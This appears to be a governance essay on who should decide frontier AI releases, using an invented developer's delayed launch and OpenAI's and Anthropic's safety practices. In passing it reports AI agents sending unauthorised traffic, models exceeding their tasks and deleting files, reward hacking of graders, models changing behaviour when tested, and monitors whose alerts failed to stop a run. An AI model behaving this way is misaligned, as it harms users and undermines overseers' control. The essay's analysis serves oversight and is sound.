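In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but note that the evaluators still could not stop anything. A company that wants to keep the veto in-house can at least let its board appoint the safety officer, set her budget and decide whether to dismiss her. Giving her a fixed term of several years would also help.

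Executives often object that reviewers understand a model less well than the people who trained it. They are usually right, and the problem is worse when the research team controls the evidence. Schuett warns that reviewers may not realise they see only what the research team chooses to show them. A reviewer therefore needs the original logs as well as the summary, enough technical staff to run her own tests, and written answers from the research lead. These measures narrow the gap but cannot close it. However, she only needs to know enough to notice when an explanation is missing, which takes less expertise than building the model.

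She also needs time. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They had full access, and their own company had built the system. SecureBio, by comparison, had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They also want a published rule, set in advance, for which checks must be complete before the next step. They warn against treating the two figures as a safety score, because a long review can still be a bad one. But the figures would show if a company kept building faster while giving its reviewers the same few weeks.

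Reviewers' independence is hard to keep even after a company has arranged it well. They work beside researchers, like many of them, and may hope to join their teams. Fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before a reviewer can take a job with the developer all help, but Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that such rules only reduce the dependence and make it easier to see. Bringing in new reviewers more often would weaken friendships, but the newcomers would know less about the models.

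### Naming the person who overrides

A named higher body must be able to reverse a veto, or reviewers could block a release indefinitely, but overrides could then become routine. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make overriding uncomfortable by recording who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. The company has to write down the objection before the decision, because a later record would show only that someone complained.

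The public would see a summary naming the person who overrode the warning. Only the independent supervisor would know the objectors' names, so that a junior employee could object without damaging her career. The paper's model for this is the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop production without fear of punishment.

Decisions should rest with a named person, though this may seem harsh, because after a committee decision everyone can easily remember having had doubts. The European Union's banking authority (EBA, 2025) consulted on similar rules for banks, under which each board member, senior manager and head of a key function would have a documented statement of their role. But with too much personal exposure, people choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge decision-makers on what they knew and how they answered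 the objection, even if the release later went wrong.

They also want proof that the veto works. A veto may go unused because every model was safe or because reviewers were afraid to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and held broad powers over it, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. A developer can rehearse a refusal while independent observers watch, or admit that it has never tried one. The number of decisions that changed after an objection is a better measure than the number of launches stopped, since good reviewers often get problems fixed before a launch has to be stopped.

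Much of this is sensible, but nobody has shown that it works at an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories behind their proposals cannot show this. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

### Safety cases as evidence

Whoever holds the veto needs a safety case to judge, not just test scores. In a safety case, the developer makes a claim, such as "this model will not act outside the user's task in ways that cause serious harm", and divides it into smaller claims, for example that the tests resemble real work and that a monitor catches whatever the tests miss. The developer gives evidence for each smaller claim and explains why that evidence is sufficient. A reviewer who disagrees can point to the step that fails, which gives the research team something specific to fix.

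British regulators first formally used safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers in industries that use safety cases start the case when they begin designing a system and revise it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that frontier AI researchers have concentrated on the moment of deployment, when the argument tends to become that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. People trust an aircraft engine partly because of testing, but also because of the choices its engineers made throughout development.

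This criticism applies especially when a date slips. A team that writes its safety case in the last week already knows which conclusion it needs. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision someone has already made. Reviewers can guard against it by reading early drafts during training, while the model is still fairly easy to change.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He thinks reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to continue, and companies would go on taking the same risks with formal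 approval.

If Westover is right, a strict reviewer would have to refuse every sufficiently capable model, and few companies would let her keep that power for long, while a lenient reviewer would make dangerous launches look respectable. This is the most serious difficulty for a binding veto, because independence and good records cannot make up for missing knowledge. They could still help a reviewer say openly that the evidence is inadequate, rather than approve a model because everyone else is ready to launch. Westover also objects that checks at deployment may come too late, since thieves could steal dangerous research before a company releases anything. Vetoes over training, such as OpenAI's, apply earlier and so partly answer that objection.

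### The veto on 1 October

Suppose the invented developer had adopted a veto in the spring. The board appointed a safety officer for a fixed term, and only the board can dismiss her. She can block any release that does not meet a written safety requirement. Appeals go to three directors whose pay does not depend on sales.

On 24 September the officer receives the failed test result and the full transcripts at the same time as the chief executive. The company set the limit before testing, so the launch stops without anyone having to argue for a delay. By the evening of 25 September the officer has written a one-page refusal. In it she gives the limit and the measured rate, and says she would change her mind if a repaired model passed a new test on tasks as long as customers' real ones. The chief executive still has to give an answer that day, but is now deciding what to tell customers who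 had planned for 1 October.

The head of sales thinks the test exaggerates the fault, and he now has to show that it does. He spends two days with the reviewers, reading a sample of the cases where the model went beyond its task. If it mostly corrected spelling mistakes that nobody had mentioned, the officer can withdraw her refusal and record why. If it deleted files or sent emails without permission, he will find it hard to argue that customers would hardly notice.

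Suppose the sample is mixed and he appeals on 28 September. The directors read his case, the officer's refusal and a written reply from the research lead, and they must decide by 30 September or the refusal stands. They could approve a launch with the new monitor, but only if engineers had tested it on this model, which would be hard to do properly in two days. They could uphold the refusal, which would move the release to 15 October at the earliest. Or they could reverse it and allow the launch. Those who voted for release would then record their names and reasons, and the company would publish a summary of that record.

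Lowering the limit now requires the officer's agreement, so a single meeting is no longer enough. Without her agreement, a new limit applies only to later models.

The officer may be wrong. If the fault is trivial, the company will have annoyed its customers and lost at least two weeks of sales for nothing. The company can find out by running both the original and the repaired model through the longer test. The result will come too late for 1 October, but it will give the directors some idea of how far to trust the judgement of the officer and the head of sales when they next disagree.

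## The case for giving the decision to research leadership

People who want research leaders to make the release decision see little sense in giving it to someone who knows the model second-hand. A safety officer with a veto learns most of what she knows about a model from the researchers who trained it. The researchers have watched it fail for months, and only they can fix it.

When OpenAI's staff began using its model for long tasks and found faults, researchers looked for the causes. OpenAI said its models became worse at remembering their instructions as a task went on. The researchers trained the model to remember better, and it then behaved as intended for longer. A safety reviewer could have noticed the bad behaviour and refused a release, but would have been less likely to find the cause and could not have fixed it.

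Research leaders can also act before there is a release to review. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in remarks that the blog thezvi reproduced. Even a model that is never released can do damage, because developers use models to produce training data and to score other models' answers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a faulty model passes its faults on to more capable successors. A committee that examines only the finished model may never learn that an unreliable model scored its answers during training.

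A research executive who will be blamed for an accident also has good reason to deal with safety early, while the model is still easy to change. This incentive works only if the executive is actually blamed, which OpenAI has tried to ensure for training.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its frontier models. They require the training team to argue in a safety case, before a run starts or continues, that it can control the risks. The safety case must cover how the team trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it.

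On behaviour, the team has to check its training data and the graders that score the model's attempts. A badly designed exercise can reward cheating, for instance by giving full marks to a program that passes the tests without doing the job. OpenAI uses AI agents to find and repair such exercises. It also tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested and changes its behaviour in response.

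To contain the model, engineers keep it in an isolated environment and repeatedly try to break out of that environment themselves. They store records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter, so that investigators can later reconstruct an incident. The monitoring system should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, even if it raises some false alarms.

The written dissent by another team member must include a separate risk estimate. Any senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Senior research managers also answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts both in their performance reviews. The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true. The company must have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a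 new problem that undermines the case, such as a security hole.

The automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts adds to an earlier rule that relied on people. In August, OpenAI said its most serious alerts went to the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The automatic pause helps when nobody responds, but acknowledging an alert is easier than resolving it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours. Because someone had responded, this kind of pause would not have stopped that run sooner.

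After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to try to find the cause, for example by removing one element of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. They also trace where else the company used the faulty model, in case it produced data for another model. OpenAI promises to publish the findings and to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

### If the same rules covered release dates

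If OpenAI extended these training rules to launches, a head of sales who wanted to keep a launch date would have to persuade all the senior reviewers, none of whom is responsible for sales. At present, that person needs to persuade only the chief executive. The company would also need an appeals process.

Reviewers would come under more pressure when stopping a launch than when stopping a training run. A paused training run wastes computing time, but engineers can usually resume it from a saved copy. A missed launch breaks promises to customers and is visible to everyone, including rivals. OpenAI's willingness to let senior reviewers stop a run is therefore weak evidence that it would let them stop a launch.

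The automatic pause could work for releases too. The launch date would lapse unless every reviewer had signed a completed safety case a week beforehand. Someone would then have to take responsibility for going ahead, and a team that was late with its evidence would lose its launch date.

Performance reviews would be harder to adapt. Monitors can spot a fault in training within hours, but a released model may do its worst damage a year later, after the executive has collected a bonus or moved to another company. Users may also have caused the damage through misuse, which makes it less clear how much the executive is to blame. A company could hold back part of the bonus until the model had been in use for some time.

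### OpenAI moves safety into research

OpenAI has already given research leaders more control over safety work. In July 2026 its safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo that WIRED saw. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", which increased the demands on safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, left the company, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement.

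The reorganisation of the preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, was more controversial. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and hacking. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The spokesperson said that research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

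By both accounts, OpenAI divided the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether the people doing it still form a team. If the spokesperson is right about the reporting lines, at least Jain can compare the dangers and notice when one model poses several.

According to 龙's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, a summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman defended the changes by saying that the company's technical progress required stronger safeguards, so it had integrated research, safety and security more deeply into model development. His argument is reasonable, because someone who tests a model's hacking ability can do more good working beside the people who train it than sending them a report after they finish. But some staff were uneasy, and one said colleagues feared not being ready.

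The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, objects that the merger puts safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases, because Glaese reports to Chen. This objection is persuasive for disputes over dates but less so for everyday work. A head of safety who vetoes a training run may now be opposing her own manager and her manager's manager. The September guidelines formally allow the veto, but she may be reluctant to use it. Refusals were still possible after the merger, since OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra two months later.

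### Researchers as judges of their own work

The people who trained a model have usually argued for its design and spent a year on it. They may see a fault as something they can fix later because they have fixed so many others. The written dissent helps correct for this, but its author belongs to the same team and may want a place on the next project.

Researchers also gain standing from more capable models. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) gave Chen an expanded role, with responsibility for pushing the frontier "in capability and safety". An executive can pursue both for most of the year, but in the week of a launch he may have to choose, and a record-breaking model will do more for his reputation than preventing an accident.

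Research leadership does not protect a decision from commercial pressure either. TechBriefly (2026) summarised a Financial Times report, based on accounts from ten current and former employees, that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, the vice-president who had led work on its o1 reasoning model, left in January to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. Brockman himself was building a leadership team that he hoped would help OpenAI overtake Anthropic among business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A research lead whose computing budget depends on sales has reason to care about the launch date, even if nobody from sales takes part in the decision.

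Control of computing power matters for safety work too. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused requests for chips from its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. The company had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but the team never came close to getting that much. Altman says OpenAI has since moved a lot of computing power to alignment and monitoring. But the earlier case shows how managers can weaken a safety team without rejecting its advice.

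Researchers who are expert in training a model may not understand the harm it can do outside the company. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, and that if they draw it too narrowly, they never address some of the risks. Researchers may draw the boundary around the model, which leaves out questions such as whether a hospital could cope with a wave of AI-assisted break-ins, and even a brilliant machine-learning researcher may know no more about that than the head of sales does.

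### Unfinished models and dangerous models

A research lead may refuse to release a model simply because it is not good enough yet. This quality veto delays a launch just as a safety veto does, but the case for making it binding is much weaker.

It is reasonable to let commercial managers overrule a research lead on a model's quality, as long as they tell customers about its faults. Customers who know that a model writes poor code may gladly accept it at a lower price, and commercial managers often know better than researchers what those customers will tolerate. However, warning customers does not protect third parties, such as a hospital that a criminal hacks with the model's help.

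Managers also learn more from their mistakes about quality than about safety. If they release a poor product, complaints arrive within days. Severe accidents are rarer, so a manager could overrule several sound safety objections, see nothing go wrong and conclude that the reviewers worry too much.

Even if a research lead can veto unfinished models, a safety veto is still needed, because the model she considers her best may also be the most dangerous. Astra's hacking ability, for example, made stronger safeguards necessary, but a quality review would have counted it as a success.

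Some faults are both quality problems and safety problems. A model that exceeds its instructions annoys the customer, but it may also delete a stranger's files. The company should treat such a fault as a safety matter if it could harm outsiders. The research lead should not make that judgment alone, since she could call a quality problem dangerous to gain time, while the head of sales may be tempted to call a dangerous fault a quality problem to avoid a delay.

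### Which decisions must people keep?

The claim that researchers know a model best assumes that they built it themselves, but AI agents now do much of this work. Pistillo and colleagues report that by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. Developers have reported that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Agents also summarise and analyse test results, so a research lead may know a model largely through other models' reports.

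Pistillo and colleagues found that people still make the important go/no-go decisions, but the team expects pressure to hand these to agents as well. Once agents do everything else, human approval becomes the slowest step. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The company is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

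The paper suggests that developers publish a list of decisions they will never delegate, such as approving an expensive training run, letting staff or the public use a model, weakening the monitoring of agents, and delaying or pausing work because of a risk.

The case for keeping people in charge is strongest where a mistake is hard to undo, as with releasing a model or weakening its monitoring. The same applies to restarting a run after a safety pause, because whoever restarts it is deciding that the danger has passed. The case is weaker for pausing a run, because people can reverse an unnecessary pause fairly easily. OpenAI already lets software pause training. An agent could still abuse that power by stopping a safety experiment, so a person should review each pause soon afterwards.

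Rosenbacke and colleagues give another reason for reserving these decisions. By their definition, a company controls a system only if someone there can notice when it goes badly wrong, object, stop it and undo the damage, and would personally suffer for failing to act. A company can fire an executive after a disastrous release, but it cannot hold an AI agent responsible in that way. They would also make a named person responsible for agents' standing instructions, because one careless instruction can determine thousands of later decisions.

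Requiring a human signature is not enough. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. A research executive deciding on a release would probably be more careful, but she would also have less time to check the work. Pistillo and colleagues propose giving decision-makers some deliberately flawed recommendations and counting how many they reject. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. People may be more alert when they suspect a test, so the results could overstate how careful they usually are. Still, an executive who approved most of the flawed recommendations should not have the final decision on a launch.

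### The research lead decides on 1 October

Suppose the invented developer has given its research lead the final decision. On 24 September she reads the transcripts of the failed test herself, although an agent has already summarised them. The model exceeds its instructions mostly towards the end of long tasks. She suspects it is forgetting them, and her team has fixed that kind of fault before. That afternoon she moves the launch to 15 October.

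The head of sales cannot overrule the research leader, but he can remind her that revenue from this model will pay for her next training run. She keeps to her decision because she thinks a proper repair is worth a two-week delay.

On 14 October the repaired model passes the original test. On a new test with longer tasks, it still exceeds its instructions slightly more often than the limit allows. The safety reviewers advise another delay. The research lead chose the repair and promised the new date, and her team is eager to start on the next model. The fault is much rarer than before, and she could easily decide that this is good enough.

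If the company had copied OpenAI's rules for training runs, the head of safety could refuse at this point, and the research lead would have to repair the model again or appeal. If the research lead has sole authority, she can launch the next morning without the sales department having to overrule anyone.

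## The case for leaving the decision to commercial or general management

The main reason for leaving the decision with management is that the chief executive has to find the money for the next model and explain any delay to customers, responsibilities that safety officers and research leads don't have. Leaving it with management could mean that the chief executive decides after hearing everyone, that a head of product decides within risk limits other people have set, or that the revenue organisation can overrule a safety objection. Critics of AI companies tend to fear the last of these.

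### Who defends what

Letting the chief executive decide is the ordinary arrangement, and the company openly endorsed it in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Fewer people argue that the head of product should decide, though the European code allows it and the three-lines model already makes product managers responsible for the risks they create. The practical argument is that most launches are routine. OpenAI expects that most of its deployments may need few safeguards beyond those it built for earlier ones. A chief executive doesn't need to study every small update, and a head of product knows better than anyone which features customers are waiting for. This arrangement works only if she can't change the limits or decide for herself whether a model has met them.

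No frontier developer argues in its published framework that commercial managers should be able to overrule a safety objection. The idea appears mostly as an accusation, as when some employees complained that OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. Even that complaint was about leaders who put the date first, not about a rule giving commercial managers the final say.

### Weighing benefits against risks

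Delaying a release can also hurt people. In its October 2026 policy proposals, OpenAI described a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders of computer systems an advantage over attackers. If a company holds back a model that is good at finding security holes, a hospital's technicians have to wait for it. A reviewer who will take the blame for accidents has little reason to consider the harm caused by delay, whereas a chief executive can weigh it against the danger of release. Still, the company could give the model to vetted defenders first, so this is a better argument for a restricted launch than for a full one.

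Some companies, called public benefit corporations, also have a legal duty to consider more than profit. Anthropic is one of them. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A head of sales is badly placed to strike that balance. The duty does not specify how much weight a chief executive should give each interest, so two honest people could apply it to the same model and disagree.

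Revenue also pays for safety work, such as the computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring. This argument is hard to dispute over several years, since Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It is much weaker over a month. Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so a late model would not have emptied the safety budget. OpenAI has less financial room, having made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). But even a rich company may not spend the money on safety, as OpenAI's superalignment team found.

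### Learning through release

Testers cannot find every fault in a laboratory, because customers give a model odd instructions, connect it to old software and leave it running overnight. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) named "iterative deployment" as one of the foundations of its safety framework. This means releasing models in steps and using what happens at each step to improve the next.

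OpenAI's framework offers some support for the idea. It treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. But some of the abilities users discover will be dangerous, and if testers are likely to have missed them, a good test result is also a weaker reason to release the model.

How much a company should rely on learning from problems after release depends on what could go wrong. If a model formats spreadsheets badly, customers complain, engineers fix it and little harm is done. But the main categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* cover only harms that are immediate once they happen or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also concedes in a footnote that experience from past releases is of limited help with new kinds of severe harm, since a company may need strong safeguards against something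 that has never happened. For example, a company can't wait until someone uses its model to make a new biological weapon before adding safeguards.

A company can learn a good deal without a full launch. When OpenAI's staff tried its model for long tasks, they found faults that the formal tests had missed, without harming customers. A company could then let vetted customers try the model. Releasing in stages takes longer, and a few hundred careful users will miss things that millions would find, but the company can still find most ordinary faults before it has to risk serious ones.

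### When a rival has already released

If criminals can already use one company's model to break into computers, a second company that withholds an equally capable model protects few victims and loses customers to the less careful developer.

OpenAI included a version of this argument in the *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then it must meet three conditions:

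- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

This is narrower than the argument a sales team might make in the week of a launch. A rumour that a competitor is about to launch would not be enough for OpenAI to relax its safeguards, and it would have to examine the competitor's safeguards first.

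Because OpenAI must remain more protective than its rival, it cannot lower its safeguards to match the least careful developer, but it could end up only slightly more careful, and so could every other company with the same rule. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. Several companies could each conclude, perhaps correctly, that one more release adds little risk, even though all their releases together add a lot.

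A rival's release can also affect a decision when OpenAI does not invoke this clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it reviews a launch, so a careless competitor may make OpenAI's own residual risk look more acceptable. The three conditions do not apply in that case unless OpenAI formally adjusts its requirements. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change these rules.

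The argument that rivals will release similar models anyway applies mainly to misuse. A criminal may be able to get the same help from a rival's model, but a rival's launch does not stop this company's model from deleting customers' files.

Competition hasn't stopped companies from pausing. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic insisted that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models a month after Mowshowitz concluded from its October filing that it would not slow down on its own. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressures and how hard it is to verify alignment. OpenAI wants developers to act together and governments to change the incentives, which would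 leave each company with less to fear from waiting.

### What a four-week delay costs

Commercial managers can usually estimate the cost of a delay, which gives them an advantage in an argument with reviewers who can't estimate the cost of an accident. OpenAI had about $50 billion of annualised revenue at the end of November 2026, according to Landymore's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI estimates this yearly figure by combining what it earns from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products.

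If a new model added 5% to annual revenue of $50 billion, it would bring in $2.5 billion a year, or about $48 million a week. A four-week delay would cost about $192 million in revenue if customers never made those purchases later. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| $50 billion a year, a 5% increase, four weeks, all sales lost | $192 million |
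| As above, but customers make half the purchases later | $96 million |
| As above, with all sales lost but a two-week delay | $96 million |
| Four weeks, but the model adds only 1% | $38 million |
| Four weeks, but the model adds 20% | $769 million |
| Four weeks and 5%, with annual revenue of $67.2 billion | $258 million |

The $67.2 billion is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, a figure that Mowshowitz gives.

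The revenue added by the new model is the most important number and the easiest to exaggerate. Insiders blamed OpenAI's flat sales on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model adds no revenue, delaying it loses no sales. But OpenAI had also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and its revenue was 20% below what it had hoped for. The cancellation may have caused some of that shortfall, although the *Journal*'s sources did not give it as the reason.

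The table shows revenue, and the company would lose less in profit. At the 11% adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic, sales of $192 million would yield about $21 million in profit. The lost profit is probably higher than that, because the company has already paid to train the model and only has to run it.

Losing existing customers could be worse than missing new sales. A delay that drove away customers worth 1% of OpenAI's revenue for a year would cost the company $500 million. Large customers can leave quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since their dispute over military use. That dispute was political, so the case is weak evidence of how many customers would leave over a late model.

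None of these figures includes harm to outsiders. To be worth $192 million in avoided harm, a delay would have to reduce the chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage, the lower threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, by about 19 percentage points. For an accident that does $200 billion of damage, a reduction of about 0.1 points, or one chance in a thousand, would be enough. Reviewers can rarely estimate a risk that precisely, but the comparison shows why a delay that seems too expensive for a minor fault can be worthwhile when the fault could be catastrophic.

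A company that counted only its own losses would underestimate the full cost of a catastrophe, and insurance may not cover the difference. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The calculation also leaves out the cost of withdrawing a model after release. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government restricted their export, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It later restored them, but told investors that similar measures could seriously damage its reputation. If a model supplied a third of $50 billion in annual revenue, two weeks without it could cost up to $641 million, though some customers would use an older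 model instead. A withdrawal can cost more than a delay because it interrupts existing sales.

### Sales targets, shares and listings

A head of sales may get a bonus for meeting each quarter's target. If a launch slips from late September to early October, the company may get most of the revenue a few weeks later, but the head of sales may lose the bonus. Someone else would probably have to deal with an accident the following spring.

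When a company plans a stock-market listing, everyone who owns its shares has a similar incentive to want good news beforehand. Anthropic said that both it and existing shareholders were selling shares in its offering. Landymore reported that the company raised $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

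Caution can also benefit a company that is going public. In April, while Anthropic was withholding its Claude Mythos model from the public, Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that doing so could help the company in the long run. Anthropic's valuation was then around $380 billion, and it had roughly quadrupled by November. Investors evidently didn't punish the company much for holding back, though its sales were growing fast and they had plenty of other reasons to buy.

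OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible listing in June. In September, Altman ruled out going public in 2026, saying it would be an "ill-advised moment" given everything happening in safety, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). This removed one deadline, but OpenAI still needed money, and private investors can press for growth as hard as public ones. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown 20% between June and July, then barely moved in October and November, and Landymore cited a report that the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

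The chief executive feels this pressure too, and may own more shares than anyone in sales, but he also has to deal with regulators, lawsuits and researchers who resign. Freedman thought OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. A head of sales can meet all his targets by launching a dangerous model on time, whereas a chief executive who does so has failed at part of his job, as long as the damage appears while he is still in the job and somebody can dismiss him. That is a fair reason to let a chief executive, but not a head of sales, weigh revenue against safety.

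### The chief executive decides on 1 October

Suppose the invented developer has OpenAI's revenue and expects its new model to add 5%. On 25 September the head of sales tells the chief executive that waiting until 15 October will cost $96 million. She asks how many of the signed customers would cancel. He admits that very few would, because they have built their own products around the model. The company would therefore still receive most of the $96 million, but two weeks late.

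He adds that a competitor launched a similar model on Monday. That launch has no bearing on how their own model behaves. She asks the safety reviewers what the model does when it goes beyond its task, and they show her two tests in which it deleted files it had no reason to touch.

The research lead points out that the fault appears mostly near the end of long tasks. The chief executive asks whether they could launch on 1 October for the signed customers only, with a cap on task length, and release the full version after the repair. The reviewers agree to rerun the test with the cap in place, and the chief executive agrees to wait if the model fails again. Customers who wanted the model for long tasks will be annoyed. The plan may not work, but the person who proposed it had to consider both the customers and the files.

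If the head of product had been responsible for the decision, within limits set by others, the failed test would have stopped the full launch without a meeting. She could have proposed the capped version, but whoever set the limit would have had to approve it.

If the head of sales could overrule the reviewers, he would release the full model on 1 October because he believes the test exaggerates the fault. For several weeks, nothing would change his mind. Then in November, near the end of a long job, the model would delete records belonging to one of his customers' clients. He would still be on course to meet his quarterly target, while the chief executive would spend December dealing with the deletion alongside the company's lawyers.

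## The case for giving the board the last word

Inside a company, only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. It can order her to reverse a launch and dismiss her if she refuses. Supporters of giving the board the last word argue that somebody above the chief executive has to be able to stop a launch she wants, because safety officers, research leads and heads of sales usually report to her.

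Directors can also demand test results, hire outside experts to check them and change how the company pays its executives. Most directors have no job at the company to lose. They can also prepare for a delay in advance. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) recommends that the board ask the chief financial officer, before it approves a launch, how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts, cash and executives' pay. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and a model expected to add 5%, the delay would cost up to $616 million in sales. A board that learns this early can set money aside or tell the sales team not to promise customers a fixed date.

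Sharma also wants companies to state in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it. Like Rosenbacke and colleagues, he would require whoever overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman, the chief executive, among its members. After the committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in September 2024, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company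 leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee and the full board could delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed".

A year later, the committee's powers became part of a legal settlement. OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and a commercial company that the nonprofit controls. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object if certain conditions were met.

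Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power is broader than a veto tied to a written requirement, because managers cannot prevent a halt by lowering the requirement or pointing to a test the model has passed.

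The committee belongs to the foundation, so it needs legal authority over the commercial company. OpenAI agreed to give the committee, by contract, an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The memorandum leaves the details to that contract, including whether the committee must approve every major launch or only has the right to step in. Kolter described the power more mildly in an Associated Press interview that UNB carried soon afterwards: "We can request delays of model releases until certain conditions are met." He would not say then whether the committee had ever done so, but he has since testified that it formally requested a delay twice.

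Other conditions require the committee's chair to sit on the foundation's board but not the commercial company's, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). He may attend all the commercial board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, the foundation also had to have at least two directors, including the chair, who did not serve on the commercial board.

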